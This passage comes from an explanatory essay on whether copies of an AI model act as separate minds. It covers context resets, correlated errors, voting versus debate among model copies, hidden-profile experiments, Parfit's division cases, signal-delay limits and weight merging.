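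| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Five-step agents, predicted | Five-step agents, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

These figures leave out percentage fees, because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong. When Anchan and Sen scored only whether the final balance was exactly right, the five-step agents were still more accurate at all three lengths, by 64% to 49%, 18% to 4%, and 10% to 0%.

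The five-step agents had extra tokens for writing their notes. On ledgers of 20 transactions, they wrote about twice as many tokens as the single agent. At 100 transactions, the two wrote almost the same number, because the single agent's reasoning got longer as its context filled up. On these longest ledgers, the five-step agents did better while processing only 200,000 tokens of input per ledger, compared with about 2 million for the single agent.

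This is good evidence that resetting the context helps this model with this task, but weaker evidence for the theory. All three ledger lengths were past the predicted crossover, so the test didn't check whether a single agent wins on short ledgers. The uncertainty range for the estimated handoff loss included zero. Anchan and Sen also chose their method of analysis only after all the runs were complete, so although the predictions didn't use the five-step agents' success rates, they weren't made in advance.

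Long contexts affected the same model differently in an earlier trial. The model solved arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text, and its error rate rose only from 5.5% to 6%. But as the text grew longer, it more often failed to follow an instruction at the start to put the answer on its own line. With the longest text, it left out that line in 51 of 200 replies, although 47 of those replies gave the right number. A program collecting the answers would have counted all 51 as failures. Repeating the instruction next to the question might fix much of the problem without a second agent.

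### What developers report

Companies that build multi-agent products have also described their experience, but these self-reports are not controlled experiments. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its multi-agent research system did much better than a single agent in its own tests. But Anthropic attributed much of the advantage to extra computation, as Tran and Kiela note. Its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

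In the same year Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, warned developers against such designs. It argued that agents working in parallel can't see each other's decisions, so they make choices that don't fit together. The two companies' accounts are compatible, because searches for different facts can succeed independently, while the parts of a program have to work with one another.

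Many programming tools in 2026 support sub-agents, which suggests that sub-agents are useful, but customers may value a faster answer even when it uses more computation. The reason OpenAI gives for using them is to keep the main conversation less cluttered, which has little to do with teamwork.

### A separate mind or a clear desk

The five-step agents on the ledger work one at a time. Each writes a note and stops, and the next starts from that note with the same weights. Together they are much like a single accountant who writes down the balance and the open items, clears her desk and carries on.

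Anchan and Sen's model counts a single agent that resets its own context between parts of a task as a divided system, and they describe the second agent as incidental. They mention a method by Sun and colleagues that removes finished parts of the work from an agent's context. This method gives one agent most of the benefit of a chain of sub-agents, with the same risk of losing information in the summary.

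In the functional sense of "mind", a fresh agent forms beliefs from less information than its predecessor had. But no other running agent has the rest of that information, so the two never hold different beliefs at the same time. Hobson's test of cutting the cables supports the same conclusion, because an agent that hasn't yet received its note has nothing to work on. The ledger and the Towers of Hanoi are therefore stronger evidence for managing one mind's context carefully than for needing several minds.

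The financial research is a better case for several minds, because the agents worked in parallel, each had findings the others hadn't seen, and each could have continued if cut off from the others. But a single agent could have done the same searches one at a time, clearing its context after each. The experiment didn't test this, so we can't tell whether the gain came from having several agents or from dividing the job into manageable parts.

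Whether better memory would reduce the gain from dividing the work depends on what improved. If a model made a tenth as many extra mistakes for each token of context, agents that each take one transaction would overtake a single agent at 202 transactions on the illustrative ledger, instead of 22. If long contexts did no harm, the separate agents would never overtake the single one. Better notes would have the opposite effect, because an agent that could look up any earlier detail in a reliable record would lose little in a handoff and would benefit from resetting its context more often. A system with one mind could use both improvements.

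Dividing the work would save time even if a single agent had a perfect memory. That agent would still have to read the accounts of forty companies one after another, while forty agents could read them in roughly the time it takes to read one. An equal-compute comparison doesn't measure this advantage because it counts tokens rather than hours.

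## Are copies that know the same things redundant?

Instead of dividing a problem among many copies, a system can give the whole problem to each one and compare the results, as in case (b), where a thousand copies each spend an hour on the same conjecture. A second copy could help by having information about the answer that the first one lacks, or by making another attempt with the same information and succeeding where the first one failed.

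### What copies can tell each other

Suppose five copies of a model read the same patient's notes and then discuss the diagnosis. An ideal reasoner who had read the notes would learn nothing about the diagnosis from the discussion. This follows from a result that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves for any exchange of messages. Let Y be the right answer, S the evidence that all the agents share, X₁, …, X_K the evidence that only agent 1, …, K has, and H the full record of their messages. Then

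if I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S) = 0, then I(Y; H | S) = 0

The condition means that the private evidence adds nothing about Y for someone who already knows S. It holds automatically if the agents have no private evidence. Each message depends only on the evidence, earlier messages and chance, and a random choice inside one copy has nothing to do with which disease the patient has. So when the condition holds, the record of messages can't add any information about the answer beyond what is in the shared evidence. Knowledge from training counts as shared evidence because it is in the weights that all the copies have.

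Real models aren't ideal reasoners, so one copy may point out a drug interaction in the notes that another overlooked. The message is useful only because the copy that sent it read the same notes better. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore warns that the result doesn't show whether discussion is a better or worse use of computation than letting each copy work alone.

Private evidence can make messages informative, sometimes in a way that is easy to miss. In his example, three agents each see one random bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The answer is the exclusive-or of the bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. An agent whose own bit is 1 gives probability 1/2 to each answer. If it learns that the second bit is 0, the answer still depends entirely on the third, so the probabilities stay at 1/2. The third bit then settles the matter. In symbols,

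I(Y; X₁, X₂) = 0, but I(Y; X₁, X₂, X₃) = 1 bit

and the same is true of the other two pairs. Anyone who judged each agent's evidence by what it reveals alone would wrongly conclude that all three agents were useless.

A single mind that received all three bits would know the answer too, without sending a message. The example is a reason to combine evidence, but not to keep it in separate minds.

### Why ten copies can count as three

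The value of extra attempts depends on how the system combines them. The simplest method is to take an average. Suppose n copies each estimate the cost of a bridge. Let σ² be the variance of each copy's error and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two copies. The variance of the average is

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The first term in the brackets comes from the copies' individual errors, and the second from the n(n − 1) ways of pairing a copy with a different one. An average of m fully independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent copies:

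m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, ten copies count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent copies, and a thousand count as 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3. The equivalent number of independent copies stays below 1/ρ however many copies there are.

| Copies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

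If one copy's estimate is typically off by £10 million, the average of ten copies' estimates with ρ = 0.3 is off by £6.1 million, and the average of a thousand by £5.5 million. If the thousand estimates were independent, their average would be off by about £0.3 million. Averaging cancels mistakes that go in different directions, but it doesn't remove a mistake that every copy shares, such as having learned the same outdated price of steel.

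When one small model answered each of a set of hard exam questions 16 times, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured a correlation of 0.49 among the answers. By the formula, the 16 answers count as 1.9 independent answers. They are correlated because the model nearly always gets certain questions right and certain others wrong. The copies didn't influence each other, since each answer was a fresh random draw.

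### Votes and checkers

The formula describes averages, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cautions against using it to predict how accurate a vote will be. Suppose a question has two answers and each copy independently picks the right one with probability 0.6. A vote of five copies is then right 68% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 98%. If the probability is 0.4 instead, the vote of five is right only 32% of the time, and adding copies lowers that further. When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half the votes if it is the most common. A larger vote shows more reliably which answer the model tends to give, but once that is clear, further copies add nothing.

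Searching for something that a reliable checker can recognise is quite different, because one success among many attempts is enough. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof of the conjecture, independently of the others, and a program can verify proofs. The chance that at least one of a thousand copies succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

and with two thousand copies it is 86%. A vote would almost certainly miss the proof, since only about one copy in a thousand would support it. Nor would averaging help, because nobody can average a correct proof with 999 failed ones.

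Shared failures still limit how much extra copies can help. If the proof needs an idea that the model never has, every copy will fail. Anchan and Sen give an example in which the chance that all copies fail never drops below ρ times a single copy's failure rate. With ρ = 0.3, copies that each fail half the time would all fail on at least 15% of problems.

The checker also has to be very accurate. If one attempt in a thousand is correct and the checker accepts 1% of wrong proofs, about ten false proofs will be accepted for each real one. Programs that check formal proofs can be accurate enough, but nothing comparable exists for a legal argument or a business plan.

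### Voting against debate

Even if copies with the same evidence can't inform each other, they might still correct each other. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested this with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, on seven sets of questions in subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and logic. Five copies first answered alone. In one method, they voted on those answers straight away. In the other, they debated before voting, which meant reading each other's answers and having the chance to revise their own. Voting straight away took less computation.

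Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averaged the results over all 14 combinations of model and question set. A single run got 67.0% right, a vote among five runs got 74.7%, and a two-round debate got 71.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the extra attempts, before the runs exchanged any messages. On arithmetic, the vote raised Qwen's accuracy from 81% to 99%, whereas two rounds of debate lowered it to 76% and five rounds to 67%. Debate did slightly better than voting on a few sets, including Qwen's medical questions. On school mathematics, a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 94.3% with a vote and 94.0% with a two-round debate.

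Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model in which each copy's beliefs work like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose a copy's urn contains six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so that its belief in the right answer is 6/10. It sees five answers from copies with the same beliefs, and adds a ball for each. On average three of the five are right, which gives

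(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 9/15 = 6/10

If all five are right, the belief rises to 11/15, and if only one is, it falls to 7/15. Debate can therefore move a copy's belief in either direction, but the expected belief stays the same, which makes the process a martingale. This requires that the copies whose answers a given copy sees have, on average, the same belief in the right answer as that copy.

This model treats every message only as a vote, so a copy with a valid argument has no more influence than a copy with an invalid one. It leaves out the main reason for holding a debate, that good arguments might persuade more people than bad ones. Its prediction still fits the experiment, because the average accuracy of the individual copies hardly changed between rounds.

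Debate can even make a group's vote less accurate without making any member less accurate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if copies sometimes adopt the answer of another copy chosen at random, each stays as likely to be right as before, but eventually they all agree. If five copies are each independently right 60% of the time, the accuracy of their majority vote falls from 68% towards 60% as they converge, because a unanimous vote is no more accurate than one copy's answer.

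In his own experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 hard multiple-choice questions for three rounds. They scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. A single answer scored 40.8%, and a vote of 16 independent answers scored 58.1% with 13,982 tokens per question. The difference in scores between debate and voting could easily be due to chance, but all five debaters ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five copies answering independently.

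He also ran a placebo debate, in which the copies read messages about a different question. It scored 55.0%, only 1.7 points less than the real debate. Using another call to the model to write a combined answer from the copies' answers scored 7.2 points lower than voting at the same cost.

### Nine studies with better baselines

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also collected 516 configurations of communicating agents from nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, the agents beat a single answer and the study also reported a stronger baseline, such as a vote of repeated answers. The agents did not beat the stronger baseline in 53 of these. Against baselines that used repeated answers or a matched budget, the agents scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and weren't ahead in 74% of comparisons. They scored lower on average in all eight studies that had such baselines. The ninth study, which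 matched compute less strictly, found a gain of 2 points.

The audit adds less independent evidence than the number of studies suggests, because it includes Tran and Kiela's experiments, Choi and colleagues' experiments and others already discussed, and six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits. It also provides little evidence about long tasks in which agents hold different contexts. But it does show how easily researchers can credit communication for gains that come from extra attempts when they compare communicating agents with one quick answer.

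### When each copy has a different piece

In a second experiment, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave the copies a good reason to talk by using a hidden profile, a test psychologists designed for human groups. Five copies had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favoured a decoy, and each also saw two of six further criteria that favoured the right candidate. The group could see that the decoy was the wrong choice only by pooling the further criteria.

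| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| One copy with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Random choice | 25.0% |
| Placebo debate, with messages about other cases | 24.8% |
| Debate with split evidence | 18.2% |
| Vote of five copies with split evidence | 7.7% |
| Vote of 30 answers with split evidence | 1.0% |

Extra attempts without extra information made results worse, because most copies preferred the decoy and a larger vote was more likely to choose it. Debate beat voting but still did worse than chance, and it used about thirty times as many tokens as one copy with all the evidence. All the copies mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6% of cases. When a copy's four peers all chose the decoy, that copy abandoned it only 4.4% of the time.

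Private evidence is therefore not enough, since agents have to recognise what is worth reporting and then use what they hear. The result fits the one-mind view, because a single copy given all the evidence found the task easy. But it may exaggerate how hard pooling evidence is for more capable systems, since the main model was small and the task was artificial. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tried a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 50 cases, it never found the right candidate from split evidence, though it always did from the full evidence. The model wrote 94% of its text as private thinking that the other copies couldn't read. A system could avoid that problem by requiring each copy to list its evidence before giving an opinion.

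### Different models, same mistakes

Using different models should reduce the correlation between attempts. Different weights may also contain different knowledge, so a message from another model can be informative even if both models have read the same notes. But today's models are more similar than one would expect from their different names.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how often pairs of models give the same wrong answer. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links the two directly. More accurate models tended to have more correlated errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 tested models got the same 160 exam problems wrong, out of more than 12,000. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one of these problems, and 36 of them did so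 on six others. The answer key may be wrong for some of these problems, and such mistakes would also help explain why better models agree more.

A vote among different models can therefore score lower than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a checker that always recognized the right answer could have raised the score to 98.4%. But some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, and a checker that could recognize them would need to know Colombian law better than any of the models.

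Open-ended tasks have no single right answer, so an easy question or a tempting mistake can't explain similar answers to them. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time. Most compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Across 100 open-ended requests, they scored how similar the answers were, with 1 for identical meanings. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers averaged above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, at 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page, two versions of Qwen produced the same sentence.

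*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores are high partly because all the answers respond to the same request. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some uniformity remains, but nobody has measured how alike human answers would be. In the paper's new test of 15 models, 80.5% of the answers used the river metaphor for time, and the rest included pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested.

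Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. A system that runs many copies may therefore be able to get unusual attempts by asking for them instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. But the copies would still draw on the same knowledge.

### How much difference helps

In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of making agents vary. They tested teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven sets of questions, using three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Some teams used copies of one model, and others mixed all three. In some teams, each agent also had its own persona, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician.

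| Team | Best accuracy by voting | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 65.5% | 16 |
| One model, different personas | 66.0% | 8 |
| Different models, no personas | 71.5% | 4 |
| Different models and personas | 76.9% | 2 |

Gains levelled off at about four agents for identical copies and about eight for different ones, so diversity delayed diminishing returns but did not prevent them. Yang and colleagues explain this pattern with a model in which each new line of reasoning has a fixed chance, α, of uncovering a missing piece of evidence. After K lines of reasoning, the remaining uncertainty is at most (1 − α)^K of the original. With α = 0.3, that limit is 24% after four lines and 6% after eight, so a ninth can reduce the uncertainty only slightly. Gains from identical copies level off sooner because many of the copies repeat a line of reasoning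 that the team already has.

Personas alone added only half a point to the best score, which suggests that telling copies of one model to play different experts doesn't make them very different. Mixing the models helped much more, but the scores for identical copies are averages over the three models, including the weakest. A mixed team might beat that average simply because it contains the strongest model. The study doesn't report how the mixed team compares with a team made up only of that model.

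The claim that two different agents can match sixteen identical ones needs particular caution. Neither of two agents can outvote the other, so if a system breaks ties at random, their vote is exactly as accurate as the two are on average. The gain may therefore come from which models and personas were paired. In a smaller test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, adding a second model lowered the correlation between agents' correctness by 0.175 but raised the accuracy of their vote by only 0.3 points.

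Hong and Page assume that extra copies of a solver add nothing. When a system settles a question by vote, this becomes roughly true once enough copies have voted to make the model's usual answer clear.

### When a second copy is worth running

A second copy is worth running only if it helps more than using the same computation elsewhere, such as to let the first copy think longer. For a judgement that nobody can check, such as an estimate of what a bridge will cost, a handful of copies will usually be enough. At ρ = 0.3, going from a thousand copies to two thousand raises the effective number only from 3.326 to 3.329. The extra computation would be better used to find the current price of steel.

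For the conjecture, the same doubling could raise the chance of a proof from 63% to 86%, provided that the copies have some chance of finding one and a program can check their attempts. The extra copies would help by making more attempts, even though they know nothing new. They should work separately until they have something to submit, since reading each other's early ideas would make their attempts more alike.

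These copies don't need to be different minds in any important sense. A single mind with the same checker could make the same thousand attempts one after another, with the same chance of success, but it would take about six weeks instead of an hour.

A copy that knows something the others don't is more useful than one that just makes another attempt, but only if it can report what it knows or act on it. If everything the copies know fits in one context, the split-evidence experiment suggests it is better to put it all there and run one copy. A separate copy makes more sense when its evidence is too large to send or too hard to summarise, as three weeks of failed proofs might be.

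## Do different experiences keep copies distinct?

Two copies of an AI system can begin a job with the same weights and context and end it with different opinions. If they could share everything they learned as soon as they learned it, they would go back to being one mind. Whether they stay distinct therefore depends on how much their experiences make them differ and how hard it is to merge them again.

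### From one copy to two

Suppose an instance working on the open conjecture forks at nine in the morning. At that moment the two copies have the same weights, the same context and the same internal numbers computed from it. They are exactly alike, but there are two of them, like two white billiard balls. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, would call them qualitatively but not numerically identical.

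Even with the same input, copies soon produce different text unless they also use the same random numbers. If two copies have a 95% chance of agreeing on each word, the chance that their first 100 words are the same is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The difference may be trivial, because two copies can write the same proof in different words.

Different inputs matter more. Say the system tells copy A to try algebraic methods and copy B to try analytic ones. Both start by giving a lemma a probability of 1/2. A then finds a result that is twice as likely if the lemma is true as if it is false, so its odds become 2 to 1 and its probability 2/3. B finds a result that is twice as likely if the lemma is false, so its probability becomes 1/3. They now disagree, though both have reasoned correctly. If they exchanged their findings, and the two results were independent evidence, both would return to 1/2.

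But A now spends the day trying to prove the lemma, while B looks for counterexamples. Each collects the evidence its first conclusion led it to look for. When its context fills up, each copy replaces old pages with a summary of what seems important for its own approach, so B may throw away a calculation that A needed.

As long as the weights stay fixed, deleting the day's notes would return both copies to their state at nine o'clock. If the copies also train on their own work, they acquire habits that aren't stored in the notes. Copy A, for example, might become quicker to try an algebraic trick, even on problems where the trick doesn't help.

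### Ten agents on one model

Very small differences are enough to make copies start behaving differently. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) placed ten agents at random on an empty 50-by-50 grid. All ten ran on the same small Llama 2 model from Meta. They started with no personality or memories and differed only in name and position. At every step, each agent wrote a message to any agents within five squares, rewrote a short summary of its situation, and moved one square or stayed still.

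Over 100 steps, agents that had met others tended to stay put more than agents that hadn't. Some wrote about things that weren't on the grid, with "cave" and "hill" spreading through one group and "treasure" and "trees" through another. One agent invented the hashtag "#cooperation", its neighbour adopted it, and a third agent began using it after joining them.

The experimenters also gave the agents a 93-question Myers-Briggs personality test. Nine of the ten agents had the same personality type at the start, but by the end there were five types, and even agents of the same type answered somewhat differently. The types are an unreliable measure because the agents' first answers put them near the midpoint on three of the four scales, so a few changed answers could change the type. Some of the differences may also have come from the model's random choice of words rather than the agents' experiences.

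The weights never changed in this experiment, so the agents differed only in their names, positions, latest messages and summaries of at most 256 tokens each. One instance could have read all ten summaries in about 2,500 tokens. The experiment therefore shows that different experiences make copies diverge, but not that their differences are hard to merge. Messages within a group became similar while the agents' private summaries stayed varied, which suggests that copies can exchange many messages without sharing what each has in memory.

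*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), a later study, reports that free interaction produces social structures that recur. In 2025 Takata's group also studied agents in the El Farol Bar problem, in which people decide separately whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. If ten exact copies follow the same rule with the same information and no randomness, either all ten go or all ten stay at home. Numbering the copies and sending only the first six would solve this. So copies sometimes have to differ to act well, but giving each one a different number may be enough.

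### Parfit's exam

A brief separation can also be useful. In *Personal identity and division* (2018), Speaks quotes "My Physics Exam", a case from *Reasons and Persons* in which a student has fifteen minutes left for the last question. He sees two ways to tackle it and doesn't know which is more likely to succeed. He divides his mind for ten minutes, works on one calculation in each half, then reunites his mind and writes out the better result.

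The philosopher Derek Parfit worked through an earlier version in *Personal Identity* (1971), in which a student's mind divides during a maths exam so that each half can do a separate calculation. Each half remembers everything up to the division. The half that controls the right hand can see the left hand writing, but it isn't aware of the thinking behind it and may wonder how the other calculation is going. After the halves reunite, the student remembers doing both calculations, and remembers being unaware of each while he did the other. Parfit compared such a mental history to a river that divides around islands and joins again.

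Because the student had one body and his mind was soon reunited, Parfit wanted to say that only one person took the exam. He thought there would be less and less point in speaking of one person if the halves of his mind stayed apart for good and developed differently. If they also had separate bodies and lived at opposite ends of the earth, they would be different people, who might not recognise each other if they met. Parfit was writing about persons, not minds in the functional sense, but the length of the separation matters for both.

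Some mammals do something similar when they sleep with half of the brain at a time. According to *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012), the half that slept doesn't remember what happened during that time until both halves have been awake together.

In Parfit's example, reuniting the student's mind takes no time. He has five minutes left after dividing his mind for ten, so if reuniting it took six, he would have done better to choose one method and hope it worked. Claude Code avoids most of this delay by returning only a fork's final result, but the parent then has no memory of the calculation.

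A copy whose context is about to disappear is more like the man in another of Parfit's cases, which Speaks also quotes. He has taken a sleeping pill that will erase his memory of the half-hour before he falls asleep. If he solves a practical problem during that time, he has to write himself a letter and leave it where he will notice it. Parfit had taken such pills, and once found a letter like this under his razor.

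### How wide one mind can be

No reunion can happen faster than light can travel. A neuron's cycle takes about a thousandth of a second and a microprocessor's about a billionth, which is why a digital mind that thinks a million times as fast as a human is worth considering. Suppose two copies of such a mind are on opposite sides of the Earth, 20,000 km apart along the surface:

20,000 km ÷ 300,000 km per second ≈ 0.067 seconds

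0.067 seconds × 1,000,000 ≈ 67,000 seconds ≈ 18.5 hours

For the copies, a message that seems instant to us would take most of a day to arrive, and a reply would take just as long.

| Distance | Time for light, one way | Delay for a mind 1,000 times human speed | Delay for a mind 1,000,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across a 100-metre data centre | 0.33 microseconds | 0.33 milliseconds | 0.33 seconds |
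| To the far side of the Earth | 67 milliseconds | 67 seconds | 18.5 hours |
| To Mars at its closest | About 3 minutes | 2 days | 5.7 years |
| To Mars at its farthest | About 22 minutes | 15 days | 42 years |

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures the problem with a ratio:

S = length ÷ (signal speed × cycle time)

S is roughly the number of cycles a part goes through while a signal travels from the other end of the system. For a human brain, with a length of 0.1 metres, signals at 100 metres per second and cycles of a thousandth of a second, S is about 1. With cycles of a billionth of a second and signals at the speed of light, S is 1 for a system 30 centimetres wide and over 300 for the 100-metre data centre.

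A mind can wait for more than one cycle, though. Sandberg notes that the human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds. He estimates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend to about 30,000 km before delays slowed it down. At a million times that speed, the limit would be 30 metres. By this estimate, even the data centre is too wide for one human-like mind at that speed, but a system spanning the Earth could be one mind if it thought no faster than we do.

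A superintelligence could therefore slow down to stay unified, but the design that does the most computing may not be the most unified one. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a blog post by Sandberg, considers a computer that has to radiate its waste heat from its surface. With one kind of circuit, its radius could be at most 470 metres at full speed. At about 3% of that speed, each cubic metre produces a thousandth of the heat, so the radius could be 470 km. The slower cycles let a region about 32 times as wide stay synchronised, but the whole computer is 1,000 times as wide. The slower computer therefore does more computing in total but is less like one mind, because it contains roughly 30,000 times as many synchronised regions as the full-speed one.

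Sandberg proposes a hierarchy to deal with delay. In a person, fast low-level systems handle most seeing and moving, while slower ones regulate them. We feel unified even though some of our actions begin several hundred milliseconds before we are conscious of them. A very large system could have more levels, and its highest level might make one decision in the time its parts took to do weeks of thinking. Such a system could have a single policy on questions that can be decided slowly, but on urgent ones its distant parts would be separate minds in the functional sense, because each would have to act on information that hadn't yet reached the others.

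Communication delay is hardly a problem for today's models. A model that writes 100 tokens a second would write about seven in the time light takes to reach the far side of the Earth. If its copies stay separate for a month, the reason is more likely to be the amount of information they have to exchange.

### The cost of catching up

Sandberg quotes a saying among network engineers that money can cure bandwidth problems, but not delays. Bandwidth can still be the bigger problem for a while. Sending a trillion-bit weight update by cable takes 2.5 seconds, which would be 29 days to a mind a million times as fast as a human. Also at that speed, a copy in the 100-metre data centre would wait a third of a second for the update to begin arriving.

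Physics allows much faster links than this. Sandberg gives a theoretical limit of about 1.6 × 10²¹ bits per second for one watt of light between a transmitter and a receiver, each one square metre in area, placed one metre apart. At that rate the update would take less than a billionth of a second. But if every processor must have a direct link to every other, doubling every dimension of a solid block of processors gives eight times as many processors and about 64 times as many links.

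A copy also needs time to absorb what it receives. Suppose a thousand copies each write a report that takes an hour to read and has a 1 in 50 chance of saving a reader 20 hours. Reading a report would save 0.4 hours on average, which is less than the hour spent reading it, so a copy should leave the other 999 reports unread, even though about twenty of them would have been useful.

An index with a one-line description of each report could help. If each description took ten seconds to read, a copy could look through all 999 in under three hours and choose the twenty. But the writer of a description can include only what it thinks might matter to others.

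Sotala and Valpola give the example of an economist and a physicist. A phenomenon in economics may be connected to one in physics in a way that only someone with deep knowledge of both could notice. The two could find the connection by explaining their fields to each other at length, but they would first have to know that this was worth doing. If their minds were joined, the combined mind would know both fields and could notice the connection easily. Short summaries are least likely to contain this kind of discovery, which is the best reason to merge the minds more fully.

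### Merging weights that have changed

If the copies have continued to train, a system has to combine their weights as well as their notes to merge them. This can go wrong even when the copies have learned exactly the same thing.

Take a toy model that multiplies its input x by two weights, a and b. Both weights start at 1, so the output is x. Two copies train separately until they output 2x. One does it by raising a to 2, and the other by raising b to 2. The average of their weights is a = 1.5 and b = 1.5, which gives an output of

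1.5 × 1.5 × x = 2.25x

If the system adds both changes to the original weights, it gets 2 × 2 × x, or 4x. Neither way of merging the copies gives the right answer, even though each copy gave it separately. This is a simple case of interference, in which changes that work separately disrupt each other when combined.

Models that began training from different random values can fail much worse. Consider a small network with the output

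r(w₁x) + r(w₂x)

where r leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, the network gives the size of x without its sign, so both 5 and −5 produce 5. With w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1 it does the same thing, but the two parts have swapped roles. If we average the two networks, both weights become 0, and so does the output for every input.

Copies that fork from the same trained model are easier to merge because their parts start out in the same roles. Frequent averaging, as in Hinton's scheme, keeps those roles aligned. After a long separation, training one model to reproduce the behaviour of both copies may be safer than averaging them, but it takes another training run. Merging can therefore take more work the longer the copies are apart, and may eventually stop being worthwhile.

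Brains would probably have a similar difficulty. Sotala and Valpola imagine joining people through artificial extensions of the cortex. They expect a brain to need at least days, and more likely months or years, to integrate with its extension, because each has to learn from experience what the other's signals mean. People whose extensions used a standard interface might then connect quickly, much as strangers can talk at once if they already know the same language.

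In *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, Sotala (2009) argued that copies of one person would be the first brain emulations, or uploads, to join together, because a method that worked for two copies would soon work for the rest. He expected competition to push them to join, since groups that shared information faster would do better work.

### What separated copies can be sure of

Even if copies have the resources to exchange messages, they can't always be sure the messages have arrived. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, distinguish several ways a group can know a fact. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything the members know could work it out. A stronger condition is that everyone knows the fact, and a still stronger one is that everyone knows that everyone knows it. If this continues without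 end, the fact is common knowledge.

The levels matter because people can all know something and still be unable to use it. Suppose Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is. Both say no. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes, so she must be muddy too. Bob reasons the same way, and when their father asks again, both say yes. Both already knew that somebody was muddy, but they couldn't have worked out the answer without the announcement.

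If a group of processors bases all its knowledge on one shared memory, these levels become the same, because whatever is in the memory is common knowledge. The levels are distinct when each processor has its own memory.

In the standard example, two generals are camped on opposite hills with the enemy between them. They win if they attack together, but if only one of them attacks, he loses. They haven't agreed on a plan and can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or captured. General A sends word to attack at dawn. He won't attack unless he knows B received the message, so B sends an acknowledgement. But B won't attack unless he knows the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to acknowledge that too.

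If messages can be lost, no number of them can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan guarantees one after k + 1 messages have arrived. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would also have attacked if it had been lost. Since the plan guarantees that neither general attacks alone, the other would have attacked too. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and k messages are enough. By the same argument, k − 1 are enough, and so on down to zero. But with no messages, B doesn't know that an attack is planned, so no such plan can exist.

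Halpern and Moses prove more generally that communication can't create common knowledge if messages might not arrive. They also argue that even when messages do arrive, practical systems can't attain common knowledge in the strict sense, because they can't guarantee that two processors will act at exactly the same moment. Two copies of an AI that had to switch plans simultaneously, with no risk that one would switch alone, would face the same problem as the generals.

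Copies rarely need this much certainty. If each messenger has an independent 90% chance of getting through and A sends ten, the chance that none arrives is one in ten billion, a risk that a cautious general could accept. Halpern and Moses also describe weaker conditions that real systems can often satisfy, such as a guarantee that everyone will act eventually, or within a fixed time of each other. Either would be enough for sharing most discoveries. A copy that finds a lemma to be false can stop using it at once, and the others can stop when they hear about it. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes another notion of common knowledge, for changing situations in which the traditional kind doesn't arise.

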